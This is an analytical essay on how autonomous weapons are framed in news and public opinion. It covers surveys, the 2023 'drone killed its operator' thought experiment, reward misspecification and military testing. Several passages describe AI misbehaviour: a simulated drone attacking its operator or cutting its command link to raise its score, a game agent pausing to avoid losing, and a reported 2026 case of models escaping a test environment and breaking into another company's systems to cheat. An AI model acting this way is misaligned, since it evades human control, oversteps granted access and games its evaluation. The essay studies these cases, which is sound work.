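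Paul Scharre, who led the work on the 2012 directive, has a different impression. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defense think tank, quotes him as saying he is continually struck by "how much the Terminator films influence debate on autonomous weapons." The experiment does not refute him, because he was talking about people who discuss these weapons, many of whom may be science fiction fans. Nearly all American adults have also absorbed some idea of a murderous robot, so reminding them of it in a questionnaire cannot show what they would think if they had never encountered it. Young and Carpenter also could not control how many films people had watched over their lives, so fans may oppose the weapons for some other reason.

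The experiments do count against the simpler claim that a journalist can turn readers against a weapon just by calling it a killer robot. A small effect is still possible, because a survey that splits 1,000 people into two groups can easily miss a difference of a few percentage points.

### Information that changes minds

Readers respond more when a description changes what the weapon does for them. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes an experiment by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania. He asked some Americans for their views on autonomous weapons without any context and gave others a scenario. In some scenarios the weapons protected US troops, and in some they were more effective than the alternatives. Without context, 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent favored them and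 15 percent were unsure. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

Horowitz concluded that public opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context, and therefore thought it too early to say that the weapons violate the Martens Clause. The clause, a passage in the treaties on the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Supporters of a ban had cited public opposition as evidence of a violation.

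Carpenter (2016) replied in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* that Horowitz had tested only one side. None of his scenarios had the weapons malfunctioning, turning on their operators or killing civilians, though people in her survey had raised such fears. She also pointed out that about half of Horowitz's respondents remained opposed after reading that the weapons were both necessary and effective. That is close to the 48 percent who were opposed without any prompting. Carpenter's figures fit the explanation that support rose because undecided people made up their minds, without opposition falling.

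Horowitz answered that he had left out negative scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons to begin with. He wanted to see whether favorable information could weaken that opposition, and he strongly suspected that unfavorable information would increase it. The two largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether a question with no context reveals what people really think or only a first reaction to something they have barely considered. Horowitz's approach is more useful for studying journalism, since readers always encounter these weapons in a context that someone has chosen. But his experiment tested only arguments in favor of the weapons, so it did not measure how much a story about a runaway weapon would shift opinion.

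He has also described an effect close to that of the race frame. When people hear that adversaries are already building autonomous weapons, their moral qualms "go away," he said in a talk covered by The Colgate Maroon-News in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The article is from a student newspaper and is weak evidence for so strong a claim. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) examined external threats in *AI on the Battlefield?*, using a survey of 2,500 Americans that included an experiment. Later researchers cite their work as evidence that fear of what adversaries are doing is associated with more support for such weapons.

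The largest measured shift came from information about mistakes. For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 999 Americans in June 2022. Each read about a UN-backed mission against insurgents in Nigeria, in which the commander could attack a suspected training camp with either a remote-controlled drone or one that chose its own target. Only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone when the scenario gave no error rates. The odds of choosing it doubled when the scenario said that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. When the autonomous drone was modestly less likely to do so, the odds were ten times as high as with equal risk.

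Converted roughly into percentages, support for the autonomous drone rose from 7 to about 13 and then to about 60. Making the drone even safer had no significant further effect, so a sizable minority still preferred a human pilot even when the pilot would kill more civilians by mistake.

A separate survey of 300 people helps explain the pattern. Respondents guessed that the autonomous drone would choose the wrong target about 55 percent of the time, and the remote-controlled drone 37 percent. A news story about a malfunctioning drone therefore matches what most readers already assume. A report that a drone made fewer mistakes than human pilots would be more surprising and might change more minds. But skeptical readers may not accept a manufacturer's figures as readily as volunteers accept the premise of a survey.

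Accountability had less effect. Rosendorf and colleagues told one group that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians, and its members were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In another of their surveys, 57 percent said it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone. People seem to accept that autonomous drones make accountability harder, but not to base their choice on it.

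The reasons people give can also differ from the information that changes their minds. Rosendorf and colleagues cite a 2020 Ipsos poll in which 66 percent of opponents said that letting machines decide to kill crosses a moral line, while only 42 percent mentioned technical failures. Yet in the experiment, a modest difference in error rates persuaded about half the sample. Some people who call their objection moral may be worried about mistakes, and any who hold a firm principle would be among those who never switched.

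The result about mistakes also holds outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarizes a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting errors had similar effects in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Changing the enemy from a terrorist group to an aggressive state had no significant effect on support, but this does not test the race frame, which depends on the adversary having better machines.

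### Nine publics in 2026

Polls for the campaign against autonomous weapons have found broad opposition to them. In December 2018, Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch (2019), which at the time coordinated the campaign that paid for the poll, reported that 61 percent were opposed and 22 percent in favor.

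A more recent survey produced milder results, partly because it covered more than weapons. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch's *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people that January, with 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1, "not at all appropriate," to 7, "completely appropriate." The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defense system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention."

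That last system got the lowest rating everywhere, but its average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Wording probably explains part of the contrast with the 2018 poll. The new survey described a *defense* system destroying enemy *units*, which most people find easier to accept than a weapon that hunts individuals. Millar and Moon (2015) had warned in *How to Engage the Public* that asking about particular uses of a robot, or using language that makes it seem human, can bias the answers.

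Jungherr and colleagues then examined which other opinions were associated with support for the six uses taken together. The belief that AI benefits society had the strongest link, with each additional point on that seven-point measure associated with 0.45 points more support. A general willingness to use military force came next, at 0.17 points. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with the overall score, but in an unplanned follow-up analysis it did predict lower ratings for the fully autonomous defense system.

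Contrary to expectations, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. They may have been following the logic of the race frame, in which a country cannot leave a dangerous technology to its rivals. Or some people may simply think AI is important, and therefore rate both its dangers and its uses highly. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

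If the first explanation is right, a frightening article meant to warn the public about AI could increase support for military AI among readers who conclude that their own side needs it. The strong link with general optimism also suggests that people's opinions of military AI may be shaped more by chatbots than by the defense press. But Jungherr and colleagues did not ask what respondents read, so their survey cannot show that coverage of either kind produced these views.

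### From the public to the Pentagon

Public opinion can reach officials when diplomats cite it under the Martens Clause, when campaigners commission polls to press governments, or when politicians worry about voters. It is unclear whether public opinion has constrained the Pentagon on autonomous weapons. Jungherr and colleagues did not observe policymakers, and they leave open whether officials treat it as a constraint.

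Coverage probably affects officials differently from survey respondents. Horowitz points out that most Americans know little about autonomous weapons, and he borrows the political scientist John Zaller's term "non-attitudes" for opinions based on so little knowledge. One sentence of context can easily change such an opinion. A program manager who has read test reports for years is less likely to change her mind because of a headline, though she may worry about how Congress will react to it. Officials also supply many of the frames themselves. When a senator warns in Defense One of a race with China, the article is evidence of what the senator already thought or wanted others to think.

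The experiments also used scenarios, short descriptions and lists of films instead of real articles, and most measured opinion right away. A defense official, by contrast, sees many stories over many years, often with conflicting frames, and their effects may accumulate, fade or cancel out.

In Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 American adults, 73 percent of active-duty respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 65 percent did so strongly, the highest proportion of any group. Among veterans, the figure was 63 percent. The active-duty group must have been small, however, and its margin of error must have been much wider than the 3.6 points for the whole survey. The figures also combine all ranks, although an infantry soldier who expects to fight beside these machines has different reasons for disliking them than a colonel who decides whether to buy them.

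## Stories of machines that run out of control

On August 2, 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, a helicopter drone, took off from Patuxent River, Maryland, on a routine test flight. About 75 minutes later, the operators lost contact with it, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news site. The drone flew 23 miles north-northwest, into restricted airspace near Washington, before the operators switched to another ground control station, recovered the link and ordered it to land.

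Drones often lose their radio links, so designers program them to do something safe when that happens. Reporters disagreed about what the Fire Scout, a Navy drone helicopter, should have done when it lost its link and flew into Washington's airspace. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) said it should have circled, FlightGlobal said it should have returned to base, and Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) said it should have landed. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) gave the best explanation of the failure. A command from the ground apparently reached the drone just as it was about to start its lost-link routine. The software abandoned the routine, and the drone continued on its course. The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights while it dealt with the fault.

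Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who headed the command that defends North American airspace, later told reporters that commanders had considered whether to shoot down the unarmed drone or let it run out of fuel and crash, preferably in a field. AVweb's *Fallout From The Runaway DC UAV* reports that the operators regained control before anyone scrambled fighters.

Defense One's headline said the helicopter "violates DC airspace," and CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* was just as dry. Engadget and The Register, which cover consumer gadgets and computing, were obviously joking when their headlines described the helicopter as rebelling. The Register used the runaway frame only in its headline; the full article used the reliability frame and was more precise about the software than most of the sober ones.

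Popular Science's *The Terminator Scenario*, a long feature published within the following year, treated the joke with less irony. It opened with the Fire Scout "just miles shy of the White House," although a Navy spokesman had told CBS News that the drone was about 40 miles from Washington. The feature said the drone was nowhere near intelligent enough to rebel, and it quoted Werner Dahm, the Air Force's chief scientist, who dismissed the idea of machines taking over. But it also listed the Fire Scout incident with two older ones, which made the three look like a pattern. CSET counted few killer-robot stories compared with AI news as a whole, and retellings like this may be one reason the theme seems more common than it is.

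### The robots in Iraq and the cannon in South Africa

The first of the older incidents involved SWORDS, a small tank-like robot with a machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired by remote control. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. In April 2008, Kevin Fahey, the official in charge of the Army's ground combat programs, said at a robotics conference that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move." Popular Mechanics reported his remark, and within two days The Register had published *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008), with a subheading about a thwarted rebellion.

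Fahey had given a less dramatic account. He told the conference that the turret had moved without a command but that the gun had never fired by itself, Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, in the trade magazine National Defense. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, acknowledged three movements without a command, all before the robot received its safety certification. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* lists the causes as a loose wire, a broken solder joint, and a burnt-out motor that let one robot slide backward down a hill. Fahey also confirmed that the robots were still in Iraq, contrary to reports that the Army had pulled them out.

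The manufacturer's account was also incomplete. Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor* reproduces a passage in which Popular Mechanics complained that others had turned its story into a "false online rumor." The magazine added that the "technical issues" cited in a statement about the robots were still a mystery and that Foster-Miller had yet to address them directly. The robots were hardly a success. Magnuson found them in fixed positions behind sandbags because Army leaders thought them unsafe on patrol, and a Foster-Miller executive asked why, in that case, the Army didn't just put the gun on a tripod.

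Fahey warned that one really bad accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years. No such accident happened, yet the Army never fielded the 80 additional robots it had authorized, and nearly a decade later the US military still had no armed ground robots in its inventory. Officers had already lost confidence after seeing a robot move by itself at a demonstration shortly before the deployment. That was months before anyone wrote about a rebellion, so the headlines alone don't explain why the Army held back.

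The South African accident was far worse. On October 12, 2007, eight anti-aircraft guns stood in a line, 20 meters apart, for a live-fire exercise at the army's training center in Lohatla. The gun on the far right jammed. After technicians repaired it and the crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired a burst along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

Within a week of the accident, The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) asked whether a software glitch was to blame. A blog at Time magazine described "robotic cannons" that could acquire targets and reload themselves. The guns had a computerized mode, in which software keeps the barrels within set boundaries, but defense minister Mosiuoa Lekota told parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007) that the crews were not using it that day. They had set the guns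 to manual, aiming each one at its target and clamping the barrel in place. Lekota asked the media not to speculate about the cause.

In January 2008 a military board of inquiry reported that the gun had broken mechanically, at the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the mount. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A similar pin had failed in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police also ruled out software. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) quoted one dissenter, the defense contractor Richard Young, who was sure that someone had been negligent. Young believed that the gun lacked its end-stops, the parts that should have kept it from turning too far. That would be a serious charge, but it too concerns the gun's mechanical parts rather than autonomous behavior.

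Three years later, Popular Science still described the weapon as an automated cannon that fired all 500 of its rounds. Lekota had said it fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second.

None of these machines was choosing its own targets when it failed. Two of the cases involved problems with wiring, solder and a gearbox. The Fire Scout case comes closest to a warning about autonomy, because a safety routine that had presumably worked many times failed when a command arrived at the wrong moment, and a more autonomous drone would depend on such routines even more.

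### The drone that killed its operator

The next big story about a runaway machine came from a better source than a gadget site. It began at an air combat conference that the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held in London on May 23 and 24, 2023. One speaker was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who also commanded a test group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

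Hamilton described a drone assigned to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites in a simulation. The drone earned points for each site, but a human operator made the final decision and sometimes told it to hold fire. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

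On May 26 two members of the society's staff, Tim Robinson and Stephen Bridgewater, published a long summary of the conference. Only three paragraphs were about Hamilton's talk, according to Sandboxx, a military news site. *AI'll be back* (2023), a blog post, records that their subheading was "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the murderous computer network in the Terminator films. The summary called the episode "one simulated test" and quoted Hamilton as saying "we were training it in simulation," so Robinson and Bridgewater did not invent the claim that it was a simulation.

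The summary drew little notice for several days. Then The War Zone, a military news site that specialists read, quoted it at length in *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, which then had a different headline. The site had asked the Air Force for more information but published before getting an answer. It asked sensible questions in the article, such as why the designers had only deducted points for attacking friendly forces when they could have made such attacks impossible. It also stated that US policy keeps a human in the loop for lethal force, the mistake that the Congressional Research Service has tried to correct.

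General outlets were faster and blunter. On the evening of Thursday, June 1, Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* collected tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to Channel 4, the British broadcaster. Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines. Vice's notes on its own article show how the story came apart overnight:

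- At 8:37 p.m. on June 1, Vice added quotation marks around "kills" and made clearer that nobody had died.
- At 12:55 a.m. on June 2, it added the Air Force's denial that any such simulation had taken place.
- At 7:30 a.m., it added a statement from the Royal Aeronautical Society that Hamilton had "misspoke."

Hamilton now said that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had "never run that experiment" and did not need to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome." An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, instead said that the colonel's comments "were taken out of context." Hamilton's explanation is more convincing, because he had described a simulation in the first person and the context would not have changed that.

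The rest of the trade press benefited from publishing later. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Losey and Demarest, 2023) appeared late that morning and opened with the Air Force walking back the comments. Several sister publications, including Military Times and Defense News, also carried it. The article's photo caption still presented the thought experiment as showing the dangers of giving drones "too much power."

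The story continued to circulate despite the correction. On the day the correction came out, an Instagram video claimed that a drone in training "had a mind of its own," according to Tuquero's *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (2023). Versions also circulated on Facebook and Twitter. Vice rewrote its headline, but the article's web address kept the original wording, without the quotation marks. Hamilton did not say who outside the military had thought of the scenario, and Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, could not find out (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

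Fact-checkers could not inspect the Air Force's records either. Before it had Hamilton's correction, The War Zone reasonably pointed out that a spokesperson at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin. But Hamilton was the only source for the simulation, and once he withdrew the claim, no evidence for it remained.

### How a score can reward the wrong thing

The idea behind Hamilton's story long predates it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions, receives points for the results, and gradually shifts toward whatever scores highest. The points are meant to represent what the designers want. If the designers forget to score something they care about, training does nothing to make the program take it into account. Researchers call this mistake reward misspecification.

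Suppose a simulated drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and its operator vetoes strikes on four of the ten sites. A drone that obeys destroys six sites and scores 60. A drone that attacks the operator can destroy all ten, but it scores only 50: 100 points minus a 50-point penalty the designers have set for this. The designers did not think to penalize cutting the radio link, however, so a drone that does so receives no vetoes and can score 100.

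The penalty deters the drone from attacking the operator only if it exceeds the points the drone would gain, which is 10 for each site the operator vetoes. With four vetoes, any penalty above 40 is enough. If a more cautious operator vetoes six sites, an obedient drone scores only 40, while attacking the operator scores 50.

All of this also assumes that the drone may fire unless somebody tells it not to. The War Zone pointed out that if the drone needed the operator's approval for each strike, killing the operator should not have helped it. The table shows how much depends on this assumption if the drone acts before the operator has approved anything.

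| What the drone does | Score if silence means "fire" | Score if silence means "hold fire" |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 | 60 |
| Attacks the operator | 50 | −50 |
| Cuts the radio link | 100 | 0 |

Under the second rule, the drone earns points only for approved strikes, so obedience is its best policy even without added penalties. The rule has a military drawback, because an enemy who jams the radio can stop the drone from firing at all. It also leaves other loopholes. For example, the drone could score more by making doubtful targets look certain to the person approving them.

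Real programs do find such loopholes, though usually less dramatic ones. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn* (2023), Paul Scharre described a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before it would have lost, so it never lost. Scharre argued that such programs take their instructions literally or find "hacks in their reward system." They rarely understand that they have a controller, let alone decide to turn against one.

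The event in Hamilton's story did not happen, but it illustrated a real kind of mistake. Vice compared the story to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment, in which a powerful AI told only to make paperclips removes anyone who gets in its way. Hamilton's version was easier to picture because it had a drone, an operator and a tower.

Still, calling the scenario "plausible" was generous. The Tetris program shows that loopholes exist, but not that a military drone would find this one. A program could learn that killing the operator raises its score only in a simulator where the operator has a location, can die and stops issuing vetoes when dead. Someone would have to build all of those features, and would probably notice that they made this strategy possible. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop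 that he did not think it could have happened the way Hamilton described.

### The case that the story did harm

Shanahan thought "the damage was done" even though the retractions came quickly. He believed the story had confirmed the worst fears of people who already distrusted the US military with AI, and that after the retraction they decided it could have happened. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at CSET, worried that the story had made it harder for the Pentagon to explain that it was moving quickly but carefully. The Pentagon had reissued its autonomy directive only months before.

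Officers may also have learned from the reaction to keep quiet. Hamilton's job was to imagine how AI could fail, and Shanahan said Hamilton had "absorbed shots from all quarters" for doing it in public. Shanahan wanted the Air Force to have Hamilton explain to 20 defense reporters how testing works. DefenseScoop asked for an interview and got a one-sentence statement. Officers who saw this would have little reason to describe real failures at conferences, which are among the few places where reporters hear about them.

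Others saw some good in it. Michael Horowitz, who by then directed the Pentagon office that had revised the directive, said the thought experiment should *increase* confidence, because it showed that people were considering safety problems before even running a simulation. Probasco was glad that officers like Hamilton worried about such things. Scharre hoped the military and AI safety experts would talk more.

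Everyone DefenseScoop quoted worked or had worked for the Pentagon, which may be why they mostly described harm to its reputation. Nobody seems to have measured whether the story changed what the public or officials believed. When it appeared, ChatGPT was six months old, and a widely publicized open letter had warned in March of "profound risks" from advanced AI. Scharre guessed that a year earlier the story would have interested only a few people who follow military AI. If so, it drew wide attention largely because the public was already anxious about chatbots.

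The strongest complaint may be that a false example makes true ones easier to dismiss. Anyone who raises reward misspecification with a skeptical officer can now expect to hear about the drone incident that never happened. The Tetris program would have been a safer example, though it would not have spread as widely.

### Exercises and software agents

Some defense researchers have since turned runaway scenarios into formal exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps without a person directing each one. RAND ran the exercise four times, and it belongs to a larger series about the aftermath of artificial general intelligence,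 meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Writing about the series in a newsletter, Rich Girven describes the exercises as a source of feedback for a policy field that is still mostly speculation.

These exercises are thought experiments too, but RAND labels them as such. They can show how people might behave if they faced a runaway agent, but not how likely one is, because the organizers decide that in advance. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that in similar exercises, players without agreed thresholds for a national crisis spent their time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. Their difficulty is understandable, because in the first hours an agent acting on its own may look much like an ordinary hacker.

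In another exercise, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. They later saw signs of foreign interference and hints that China had achieved artificial general intelligence. Before they could choose a response, they had to decide whether to treat the crisis as a runaway system, foreign exploitation or a race with China.

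Part of the premise came true in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and broken into another company's systems. They did it to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Unlike Hamilton's drone, these models were real. Their motive looks similar to the one in the toy example, since they pursued a good result by a route that nobody had meant to leave open.

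CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) appeared six days after the disclosure and called the incident "a shift from theory to reality." It predicted more such incidents, with greater consequences as models became more capable. In *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, a commentary on the left-leaning site Foreign Policy In Focus, Gordon (2026) used the incident to argue for controls on armed drones. A model breaking out of a test to improve its score is a good reason to worry about putting similar models in charge of weapons. But it is not evidence about the simpler software that steers most drones, which leaves a gap in Gordon's argument.

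Other defense writers fitted runaway agents into frames their readers already used. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging incidents may become a persistent feature of life with AI, and that a country's gains from the technology will depend on what remains after the losses from those incidents. Jackson presents resilience as a way to compete, which makes the case for safety part of the race frame. Earlier RAND work had treated loss of control more like a natural disaster. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommended stronger security around AI models and a better safety culture among the companies that build them.

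By September the trade press was covering reckless agents as an enemy capability. In *‘It’s not science fiction’*, Barrett (2026) reported for Defense News that some experts wanted the Air Force to build trust in AI and work out how to fight fast enemy agents that might operate with less oversight than American ones.

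## Reliability and testing as the engineers' account of risk

Werner Dahm, the Air Force's chief scientist, told Popular Science that machines taking over is "not how things fail." He worried more about reliability, fearing that the military would give machines important jobs that only people had done before and find out ten years later that the technology "wasn't far enough along."

Dahm had recently led the study behind the U.S. Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), which set the service's research priorities for the next two decades. He recommended far greater use of autonomous systems, partly because people are expensive. The main obstacle was verification and validation. Verification checks that a machine meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the job. Suppose a drone's specification requires it to turn away from any aircraft within 500 feet.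 A drone that did so every time could pass verification but fail validation, because a fast jet covers 500 feet in less than a second.

Dahm wrote that highly adaptable machines could face so many inputs that testers could try only a tiny fraction of them. He called such machines "inherently unverifiable" by the methods of the day and thought a solution might take a decade or more. He also warned that adversaries might gain an advantage by fielding them without certification. The reliability frame and the race frame therefore appeared together in one of the first major Air Force documents of the period, though Dahm wanted to answer the race with better testing.

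In the trade press, FlightGlobal led its story with verification tools, which it called "an obscure niche of the software industry," and Dahm told Air & Space Forces Magazine that these tools would be his first choice for extra research money. The Air Force's own public affairs office took a more excited tone. Lyle's article, *Air Force's 'Technology Horizons' makes science fiction a reality*, compared the innovations to a Hollywood script.

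### Why testing runs short

Suppose the Army wants evidence that a drone attacks the wrong target less than once in 10,000 flights. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the drone would have a 0.9999ⁿ chance of completing *n* flights without an error. Testers usually ask for 95 percent confidence, which means flying until a drone with that error rate would have only a 5 percent chance of a perfect record. That takes about 30,000 flights, or more than eight years at ten flights a day.

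A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate. A single failure during the trial raises the requirement by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Even 30,000 perfect flights would be evidence only about flights under conditions like those in the trial. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. More flights that did not cross the line would not have exposed the fault.

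Testers also cannot try every condition. If ten features of the environment, such as light, weather and terrain, can each take five values, there are nearly 10 million combinations. A computer can simulate many of them cheaply, but the results are reliable only if the simulation is accurate. Changing the software creates another problem, because the earlier flights tested a different version.

According to Scharre, NASA got the known errors in the space shuttle's software down to zero by having teams of engineers check about 500,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. At the best error rates Scharre cites for rigorously tested software, 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 lines, its software would still have 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would probably be harmless.

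### Two Patriot shootdowns

Defense writers often illustrate the reliability frame with two accidents involving the US Army's Patriot air defense system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* is one example. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorize each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

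In late March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have corrected the mistake, but it failed. The operator trusted the computer and approved the shot. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that the identification system had performed badly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

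Commanders responded by having crews keep their launchers on standby. On April 2, electromagnetic interference made a Patriot falsely report a ballistic missile. The officer supervising the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), he only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker looked for the reported missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot died. Hawley states as fact that the seeker found the jet this way, while Scharre calls it a possibility.

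The Patriot's failure rate depends on whether it is calculated per engagement or per sortie. Two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 percent that Army investigators called "unacceptable." But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there was about one shootdown for every 20,000. That is better than the 1-in-10,000 standard in the testing example, which would have meant about four shootdowns, although many of the sorties probably never went near a Patriot.

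John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, was not surprised by the shootdowns. The Patriot's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is much less to confuse with a target. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the automatic mode, but it had no effect. After the shootdowns, one of the Army's lead technical investigators told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened."

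Hawley blamed the Army more than the computer. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which the Patriot's automatic mode had seemed to succeed, the Army reduced its crews' training and experience. He argued that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules require. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order on April 2. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

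### Scharre's accident theory and its critics

In a report published with CNAS in February 2016, Scharre drew on *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody expected, and tight coupling means one failure causes the next before people can step in.

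Perrow's main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal shut down two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve closed in the backup system, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. Another valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one. Scharre saw the same pattern in the Patriot shootdowns, which no single fault would have caused on its own.

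He then asked how much harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrected it. He compared four weapons that attack enemy radars, two of them hypothetical, and supposed that each mistook friendly or civilian objects for targets.

| Weapon | Human control | Likely harm before correction |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile with a flight of about four and a half minutes | A person fires it at a known or likely radar | One wrong target, if it is close to the intended one |
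| Harpy, which searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours | A person chooses the area | One wrong target for each Harpy in the air |
| Reusable drone that asks permission (hypothetical) | A person approves each target | Usually one wrong target before the person stops it |
| Reusable drone that does not ask (hypothetical) | A person chooses the area | Wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition |

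A drone's mistake is more dangerous if a military owns a thousand drones like it, because they would all run the same software and could all make the same mistake on the same day. Scharre called this "mass fratricide." Soldiers also make terrible mistakes, but a thousand of them are very unlikely to make the same one at once. Scharre concluded that militaries should keep a person involved whenever possible, and that testing could reduce the risk but never remove it.

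Gizmodo turned Scharre's report about reliability into something closer to a story about weapons escaping human control. It said he had warned that autonomous weapons would "likely be uncontrollable in real-world situations." Scharre had called it a misunderstanding to think of complex autonomous systems as unpredictable. He thought they might behave well under most conditions, but that it was difficult to know when they would stop doing so.

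Others doubted that the danger was so great. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report by CNA, a research organization that advises the Navy, judged the risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire from autonomous weapons to be low. It argued that people who raise these fears often forget that a weapon is only one part of a larger process, with checks before and after anyone fires it. A 2017 article from NDU Press, the National Defense University's publisher, favored a force with more autonomous systems, developed safely.

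CNA's point is good, but the Patriot was also part of a larger process, and three of that process's checks failed together in the Tornado case. The case also challenges Scharre's argument, because the human safeguard he recommended was in place and a person approved the shot. He claimed only that a person could stop the second and third errors, not that a person would prevent every error. The evidence from 2003 is mixed. Each accident destroyed one aircraft, as he would predict, but the precaution that commanders took after the first accident did not prevent the second.

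A more basic weakness of Perrow's theory is that calling an accident "inevitable" does not help a commander judge whether to expect it next week or in two hundred years, since any accident with some fixed chance of happening becomes nearly certain given enough time. Scharre admitted that nobody can accurately predict the rate in advance. His argument is most convincing where one accident would be intolerable, and weaker where an autonomous weapon would replace soldiers who make many small mistakes.

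### Flaws as reasons for funding

In Pentagon research, a program that admits its machines are unreliable can gain money as a result. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied calls for research proposals that the Pentagon issued from 2007 to 2023. They narrowed 46,175 documents from a federal grants website to 7,187 from the Pentagon, searched and sorted these by computer, and then read a selection closely.

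They found a recurring pattern in funding calls, which they named the "one small problem" caveat. A call praises a method, admits that it does not yet work under realistic conditions, and offers money to fix this. A 2021 call, for example, praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning at chess and Go, then questioned whether it would work on practical problems. *Technology Horizons* is similar. It describes the enormous promise of autonomous systems, notes that methods to verify them are missing, and recommends that the Air Force lead the research.

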